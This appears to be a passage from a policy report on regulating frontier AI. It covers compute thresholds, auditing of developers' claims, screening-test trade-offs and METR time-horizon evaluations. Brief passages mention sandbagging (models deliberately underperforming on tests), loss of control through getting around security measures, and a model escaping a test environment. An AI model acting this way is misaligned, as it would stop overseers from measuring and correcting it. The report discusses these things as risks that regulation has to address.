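Epoch also estimates how much computing power whole companies have. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* uses figures from OpenAI, the only frontier developer to have disclosed its electrical capacity over time. OpenAI had about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch converts to the equivalent of 103,000 and 1.7 million H100 chips. Computing power rose about 17-fold while electrical power rose less than tenfold, so an official estimating a data centre's computing power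 from its electricity supply would also need to know how new its chips were. Other companies are harder to assess. In *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, Epoch describes its figures for Meta and Google DeepMind as especially uncertain and acknowledges some guesswork.

Capacity figures are most useful for checking a company's total stock of chips. If its logs list 500,000 chips but credible outside estimates start at a million, an auditor should ask where the rest are. Capacity figures can't verify a single training run. At 30% of their 16-bit peak speed, 1.7 million H100s could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over two days, so almost any amount of compute reported for one model would be physically possible.

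Global sales figures allow a similar check. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Governments could add up the chips that known companies and countries declared and compare the total with the number sold. A large gap would show that many chips were unaccounted for, though not who had them. A register that tracked each chip from the factory would help find them. Ansari thinks such a register is achievable in the near term because fewer than two dozen factories made the most advanced chips as of 2023.

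### Why data and methods are harder to check

A company with 100,000 chips has a fixed total of 876 million chip-hours a year, and a chip-hour spent on one job is not available for another, so an auditor can ask the company to account for all of them. Data has no such total, so an auditor could inspect every dataset a developer declared and still not know whether the developer had used another one.

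Training methods leave even less evidence, because a better training program can use the same chips for the same time as a worse one. Parameter count and architecture are easier to check because an auditor with access to the model file can read them directly.

The most promising way to check data and methods is to repeat part of the training. The developer saves the model's parameters at regular intervals and records the data processed in between. An inspector reruns a few of these intervals and compares the results with the saved parameters. Repeating 1% of Heron's pretraining would take about 60,000 H100 chip-hours, or $120,000 at a rental price of $2 each. That is affordable, but Ansari judges that the methods still need research. The inspector would also need the developer's data and code, which are among its most valuable secrets. Even a perfect repetition would confirm only that the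 developer used a certain text, not which model wrote it, so a developer could still conceal a teacher model.

For now, officials can check most claims about data and methods only through internal documents, interviews and tests of the finished model. Penalties for false statements therefore matter more for these claims than for claims about compute.

### Who would do the checking?

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents and information from a provider under the AI Act. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model through a programming interface or the source code, and can appoint independent experts to help. It can require a provider to fix a problem, or to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying incorrect or misleading information.

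These powers give the Commission access to documents and models but do not expressly cover data centre inspections. To check a compute figure, the AI Office would do better to request job logs and cloud invoices than to test the model, since the amount of compute used can't be determined from a finished model. Inspections would help most with developers that own their chips. Ansari finds no technical obstacle to them, but they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

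California's SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices and relies on government bodies to verify what they disclose. The law does not require independent audits. Singer and colleagues conclude that the state needs to strengthen the network of organisations that evaluate AI companies.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes what thorough audits might involve. Auditors would have secure access to confidential information, including training processes and how the company divides its compute. They would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally. The paper proposes four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends it for all frontier developers. At the second, which the paper recommends that leading companies reach soon, auditors would see more confidential information and rely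 less on the company's statements. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception. The top two levels are not yet feasible, partly for the technical reasons already described.

Brundage and colleagues also want to prevent companies from choosing lenient auditors. They propose disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditing and AI companies, and an official body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They suggest looking for ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Several contributors work for organisations that already assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research. These contributors know the work well, but their employers could gain business from the proposal.

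Few people have all the skills these checks require. Auditors have to read cluster logs to judge whether the reported utilisation is plausible, and trace chips through invoices and leases. Only an experienced AI researcher is likely to notice that a "safety" project is really improving capabilities. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditing organisations form consortia or hire subcontractors when they lack expertise. A regulator could start with a few engineers and an accountant, who would recalculate each reported compute figure from the developer's logs and compare the chip-hours with the cloud company's bill.

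## How can indicators be linked to the risks that policy addresses?

A regulator that uses an indicator to reduce a risk assumes that the indicator predicts a dangerous capability and that the capability leads to harm. For cyberattacks, fairly good evidence shows that capability can lead to harm, but compute only roughly predicts a model's hacking skill. For biological misuse and loss of control, the second assumption is the weaker one. Any threshold will therefore miss some dangerous models and include some harmless ones, and where to set it depends on which error does more harm.

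### From indicator to capability, and from capability to harm

The link between compute and harm can be weaker than either the link between compute and capability or the link between capability and harm. In Mertens and colleagues' data, compute explained 45% of the variation in MMLU-Pro scores among models from major developers. Nobody has measured how much of the variation in harm is explained by capability, but suppose it were half. If both relationships were linear and compute affected harm only through capability, the two shares would multiply, and compute would explain less than a quarter of the variation in harm.

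Heim and Koessler name three things besides capability that affect harm: whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, how many people want to misuse it and can, and how well society copes with attacks and failures. Even the effect of capability on accidents is unclear, because people rely more heavily on a more capable model, but it may also fail less often. Heim and Koessler found no data showing which effect is larger.

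In cybersecurity, a test can closely resemble the harm it is meant to predict. A model that breaks into a realistic copy of a server could probably break into the original. Real cases include the spying campaign that used Claude Code and the break-in at Hugging Face. The total damage is harder to predict because defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws. The link between compute and hacking skill is weaker than the link between tests and harm, because reinforcement learning on programming tasks or a good scaffold can raise the skill with little extra training compute. A regulator worried about cyberattacks would probably learn more from hacking tests and lists of training tasks than from a more exact compute figure.

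Compute is also a poor indicator for specialised biological models. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether a compute threshold made sense for these models, because there was little evidence on how their abilities scale and data quality mattered more. The models also needed only about a hundredth of the compute that general-purpose models did, so a threshold low enough to include them would cover many developers. Training-data records are a better indicator, as the experiments with viral proteins showed.

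The link from biological capability to harm is weaker still. To cause harm, a person would have to obtain materials and do laboratory work that a model can only describe, and Maiwald and colleagues knew of no benchmark that connected their models' predictions to the ability to cause harm. Officials can't wait for data from real attacks, but trials could compare how well novices do harmless laboratory tasks with and without a model's help. These would be more informative than another written exam.

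Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and people cannot easily stop it, requires skills such as planning long tasks and getting around security measures. Evaluators can test many of these skills. Whether a model uses them harmfully depends on its goals and on the people and software watching it, so two equally capable models can pose very different risks. Evaluators may also underestimate a model's skills if it deliberately performs badly in a test, which researchers call sandbagging. The Hugging Face incident showed that models can escape a test environment, but it provides little evidence of how likely a catastrophe is.

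### A threshold as a screening test

A regulator can judge a compute threshold the way doctors judge a screening test, by how many dangerous models it misses and how many safe ones it sends for further tests. Suppose developers release 50 models in a year, 10 of which are dangerous, and officials are considering a low threshold and a high one.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models above it | 9 | 5 |
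| Harmless models above it | 21 | 3 |
| Total to review | 30 | 8 |
| Dangerous models missed | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Harmless share of the models reviewed | 70% | 37.5% |

Most of the models that the low threshold catches are harmless, while the high threshold looks precise but misses half of the dangerous models. Moving from the high threshold to the low one catches four more dangerous models and adds 18 needless reviews, so it is worthwhile if missing a dangerous model is more than 4.5 times as bad as a needless review (18 ÷ 4).

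Reviewing all 50 models would catch the last dangerous one but add 19 needless reviews, so it makes sense only if missing a dangerous model is more than 19 times as bad as a needless review. If a miss is less than 0.6 times as bad, officials should review none of the models.

| Cost of a miss, relative to a needless review | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|
| Less than 0.6 | No reviews |
| 0.6 to 4.5 | High threshold |
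| 4.5 to 19 | Low threshold |
| More than 19 | Review every model |

When a threshold misses a harmful model, the loss is the harm that a review would have prevented, which may be much less than all the harm the model does. The burden of a needless review depends on what the law requires. If developers only have to fill in a form, a miss could easily be hundreds of times worse than a needless review. If they have to delay a product for six months, the two errors might be about equally bad. A single threshold is therefore unlikely to suit both requirements.

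The results also depend on how common dangerous models are. If only two of the 50 were dangerous and the low threshold caught the same proportions of each group, about 93% of the models above it would be harmless. A regulator that starts early, when few models are dangerous, should expect most of the models it reviews to be harmless. This alone does not show that the threshold is wrong.

### The case for compute as a first filter

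Heim and Koessler's argument depends on which duties the threshold triggers. They propose that crude indicators should trigger light duties that officials can lift later, and that burdensome or permanent duties should depend on better evidence. Regulators would use compute to determine which developers must notify the government and evaluate their models, then use the evaluations to help decide which safeguards the developers need. They would allow some precautions on the basis of compute alone, such as protecting a model from theft, if the developer could drop them after showing that they were unnecessary.

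Other regulators already use thresholds to decide when risks need closer assessment. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins some ecological assessments by checking whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level, and investigates further only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess their wider risks.

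A second stage removes many of the false alarms. Suppose evaluators identify 80% of dangerous models and clear 90% of harmless ones. The table shows the average results for the 50 hypothetical models.

| Models evaluated | Dangerous models found | Harmless models wrongly restricted |
|---|---|---|
| 8 above the high threshold | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| 30 above the low threshold | 7.2 | 2.1 |
| All 50 | 8.0 | 4.0 |

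With the low threshold, 70% of the models evaluated are harmless, but only about 23% of those restricted are. Evaluating the other 20 models would find less than one more dangerous model on average. But evaluation cannot identify dangerous models that the threshold excludes, so a threshold used as a first filter should be lower than one that triggers restrictions directly.

Heim and Koessler distinguish thresholds above, at and below the current frontier. A threshold above the frontier covers only new models whose abilities nobody has seen, while one below it provides a margin of safety but covers more harmless models. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) expect more capable models to have dangerous abilities that existing ones lack. That is a reason to examine the largest new models even when their predecessors were safe.

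Heim and Koessler argue that most AI rules should not depend on compute. A small model can discriminate against job applicants or infringe copyright, and the law can address those harms through rules on how companies use AI or through duties on every general-purpose model.

### Hooker's objection

The best-known critique of compute thresholds is *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024). Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, called existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing quickly, because better data, further training and extra computation when the model is used can all replace training compute.

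One of her examples is Falcon 180B, which performed worse than Llama 3 8B, a model with less than a twentieth of its parameters. On a public leaderboard, more and more large models scored below the best model with fewer than 13 billion parameters. These comparisons are weaker evidence against using compute as an indicator than against using parameter counts, which are a poor proxy for compute.

Hooker also pointed out that no government had justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over another number. Researchers could not predict which abilities would appear at which scale, so officials had no good way to tell whether a threshold was too high or too low. In 2024, she knew of no deployed model above the US threshold, although much smaller models already produced toxic text and leaked private information from their training data. She asked governments to say which future risks justified focusing on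 the largest models when they had so few technical staff.

Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had paid too little attention to what thresholds are for, and that a first filter doesn't need to measure risk accurately. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written soon after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, makes a similar case. It argues that compute thresholds suit "anticipated" risks, meaning those from abilities models don't have yet, because such abilities will probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute. It adds that without a threshold, every start-up would have to pay for dangerous-capability tests, mostly on models that obviously pose no such risk.

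The reply works only if the filter does better than chance. In the invented case, picking 30 models at random would catch six of the 10 dangerous ones on average, while the low threshold catches nine. If better methods weakened the relationship until the threshold caught only six or seven, Hooker would be right about the filter too. A regulator can help resolve the disagreement by measuring how much better the threshold does than random selection.

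Hooker's warning about changes in the relationship between compute and risk has held up better than some of the replies to it. Heim and Koessler expected that relationship to shift gradually and thought post-training was unlikely to let a model skip several generations. They advised regulators to count only pretraining compute, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to it. Within months, OpenAI's o1 made large gains from reinforcement learning. Transformer's suggestion to count compute used for reinforcement learning, and perhaps inference, accounts for such gains better.

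Including inference compute in a regulatory threshold is difficult because, as *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes, the total would depend on how someone uses a model as well as on the model itself. The paper suggests that a law might cover models above 10²⁶ FLOP of pretraining together with some systems above a lower threshold, presumably those that can make good use of a lot of inference. The lower threshold would not have to be extremely low, since a model of GPT-4's level might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase in inference compute.

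### Would capability evaluations work better?

Heim and Koessler compared possible criteria in what they called a first-pass ranking. The ratings are their judgements from 2024, not measurements.

| Criterion | Correlation with risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of gaming | Available before training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes |
| Amount and quality of training data | Medium | Medium | Medium to high | Yes |
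| Number of parameters | Low to medium | High | Medium | Yes |
| Capability evaluations | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No |
| Risk estimates | High | Low | Medium | Yes |

A poor result in a capability evaluation doesn't prove that a model lacks the capability being tested. Small changes in the wording of a question can affect the result. A developer could also choose favourable tests or train a model to do badly in evaluations.

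Recent evaluations have had the opposite problem, with tests that are too easy for the models. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved before, and METR could not establish a limit. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it misread detailed instructions and chose poor measures of success.

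The November evaluation of Mythos 5.2 relied even more on other evidence. METR (2026) found it substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers, based mainly on one task and on information from Anthropic. Anthropic did not pay for the evaluation, but it could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. A law that made duties depend on such a judgement would need to specify who makes the judgement and what happens when the tests are too easy.

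### Spending and numbers of users

A spending criterion covers everything a large developer does, including small models that it distils from larger ones and models that it never releases. This breadth is useful because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, risk comes from how a company's AI systems, hardware and decision-making interact, so examining a single model can lead to the wrong conclusion about the company. Looking at the whole company matters most for loss of control, since developers can give an unreleased model access to the company's own code and computers.

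A spending criterion works less well for biology, where a small team can build a risky model cheaply. It also covers a rich company's harmless models along with its dangerous ones unless a second test separates them. Spending therefore seems best suited to setting duties for the company as a whole, such as security, audits and incident reporting, while what the company must do about each model depends on evaluations.

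The number of users helps predict how many people a faulty model could affect, and a larger user base makes some misuse more likely. It is one of the EU's criteria for designating a model. But a few skilled attackers can do great damage, and an unreleased model has no outside users. The number is unknown before release, and nobody can count everyone who runs a downloaded model. Transformer therefore rejects the number of users as a first filter. It is more useful for deciding which released models need closer monitoring for common failures.

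### Thresholds that follow the frontier

A fixed compute threshold covers more models each year as computation gets cheaper and budgets grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. The median forecast for 10²⁶ FLOP is 81. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run to date would give regulators a steadier workload, with a median forecast of 14 to 16 new models a year.

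Hooker proposed a different moving threshold, set at a percentile of the models released that year and applied to an index of several measures rather than to compute alone. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a briefing for policymakers based on her essay, also recommends moving thresholds and additional criteria. But a percentile depends on which models officials count. If 50 models are released one year, the top 10% is five models. If hobbyists add 150 small models the next year, bringing that year's total to 200, the top 10% is 20 models, even if the leading developers have changed nothing.

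Relative thresholds have a more serious flaw when a capability is dangerous at a fixed level, because the threshold can rise above the compute needed to reach that level. Suppose a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP can help with a serious attack, and the threshold is set at a tenth of the largest training run. If the largest run grows from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP, the threshold rises from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷, and regulators no longer review new models like the dangerous one, although they are no safer. Better training methods make this worse by letting more developers build such models with less compute.

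A relative threshold is therefore better for finding new dangers than for tracking known ones. Once evaluators have found a dangerous capability, officials need a fixed test for it that applies to later models of any size. Heim and Koessler would also let regulators adjust an automatic threshold by hand as they learn more about which models are risky.

### Combining criteria

How a law combines its criteria matters as much as which criteria it uses. If a model must meet both of two criteria, as under South Korea's rules, officials review fewer harmless models but miss more dangerous ones. If meeting either one is enough, the opposite happens.

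Suppose officials keep the high threshold from the invented case and add a rule for models distilled from larger models. The rule catches three of the five dangerous models that the threshold missed, along with four harmless ones.

| Rule | Models reviewed | Dangerous models missed | Needless reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| High threshold | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| High threshold or distillation rule | 15 | 2 | 7 |
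| Low threshold | 30 | 1 | 21 |

The combined rule is better than the high threshold alone if a miss is more than 1.3 times as harmful as a needless review. The low threshold is better than the combined rule only if a miss is more than 14 times as harmful. A well-chosen second criterion can thus provide most of the benefit of a much lower threshold, but only if the models that the high threshold misses share a feature that officials can observe.

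An index that averages several measures would reduce reliance on any one of them, as Hooker wanted. But it could miss a specialised danger, because a small biological model with one alarming ability and few users would get a low average score. Separate criteria avoid this problem if meeting any one of them can trigger a review. They also let a developer see exactly why the law covers its model, which the EU's Annex XIII does not.

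### Time horizons as a check on inputs

Regulators need a measure of results to compare with compute and other inputs. One candidate is METR's time horizon, the time a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported that time horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

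Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, explain how METR calculated the figures with its earlier set of 228 tasks. Software engineers attempted each task, typically about four times in total, and METR took the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks it had no valid measurement and used an expert's figure. It then ran each AI model on the tasks several times and fitted a curve:

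log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, α reflects the model's ability, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At a 50% chance the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2 to the power of α/β. Requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon. If β were 0.7, for example, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of about seven hours.

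The curve assumes that a task's difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Comparing compute with the time horizons of older models could lead someone to overestimate how much progress extra compute produced.

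The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a consistent error in those times, as large as the typical difference between people, could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For a horizon of 27 hours, the range would be about 12 to 62 hours. At the current rate of progress, horizons grow by a factor of 2.3 in a little over four months. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to stronger engineers, a possible bias that has not been tested.

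Time horizons also cover a narrow range of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. METR's November update included tasks that need more judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

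Results in ordinary work may be lower too. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons at 80% success with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam estimated the horizons from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the gap is stronger evidence against extrapolating METR's results than against the measurements themselves. It is still a warning for regulators, because a real attack may be as messy as real office work.

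Despite these limits, time horizons can help officials test whether compute predicts software skill. If two models used the same compute but one has a time horizon four times as long, officials have a reason to ask about that model's training methods, its data or an undeclared teacher model. Such comparisons are more reliable than absolute figures, because an error in the estimates of how long tasks take humans affects both models. Time horizons also help to interpret other definitions, such as that of Brundage and colleagues, who count a system as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best. At METR's reported rate, that would include models with a tenth of the leader's time horizon. For biology, officials need a different measure of results, since success at long software tasks is little evidence of laboratory skill.

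### How to review a threshold

A review should begin with a particular harm, such as an attack on a hospital's computers, and a test that resembles it. Officials then need development inputs and test results for the same models. The inputs should include the compute used at each stage, teacher models, relevant data and reinforcement learning tasks. Evaluators should give each model the same tools and inference budget, and repeat some tests with the best tools available.

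Officials also have to test some models below the threshold. If they test only those above it, they can count false alarms but can't find misses, meaning dangerous models that fall below it. In the invented case, 42 models fall below the high threshold, and five of them are dangerous. A random sample of five models has a 49% chance of including at least one of the five, and a sample of 10 has a 76% chance. Officials can improve those odds by also testing models that perform unusually well for their compute, but they should keep the random sample to estimate how many misses remain.

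When a threshold misses a dangerous model, officials should find out why, because the remedy depends on the cause. If the missed models lie just under the threshold, officials can lower it. If several were distilled from larger models, a rule on distillation would be more precise. If a developer left out some of its compute, the counting rule needs fixing, but the threshold may not. When a new scaffold makes an old model dangerous, evaluators should retest other old models with it. Officials should also study false alarms, and raise the threshold if models just above it repeatedly prove harmless.

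A threshold's catch rate is uncertain when it is estimated from only a few models. If a threshold catches nine of 10 dangerous models, its true catch rate could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. Officials who adjust the threshold to catch the models it missed last year may do no better next year, so they should check a proposed threshold against models they did not use to choose it.

Regulators need incident reports to learn whether capability leads to harm, because testing models cannot show this. The reports need to name the model, its tools and the safeguards that failed, and to cover incidents that caused little damage. Regulators can then see whether models with high hacking scores are involved in more break-ins, after allowing for how widely people use each model. If they are not, the safeguards may be working, or the test may be measuring the wrong skill.

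Heim and Koessler wanted officials to consider at least every couple of months whether the US order's thresholds needed updating. California's review is annual, and the legislature then has to act on it. If time horizons grow tenfold in a year, this process is too slow for the most dangerous capabilities. A regulator could examine new results every quarter and change the general threshold once a year, so that developers can plan. Between changes, it would need a power like the European Commission's to designate a particular model as soon as evaluators find that it poses a serious risk the threshold missed.
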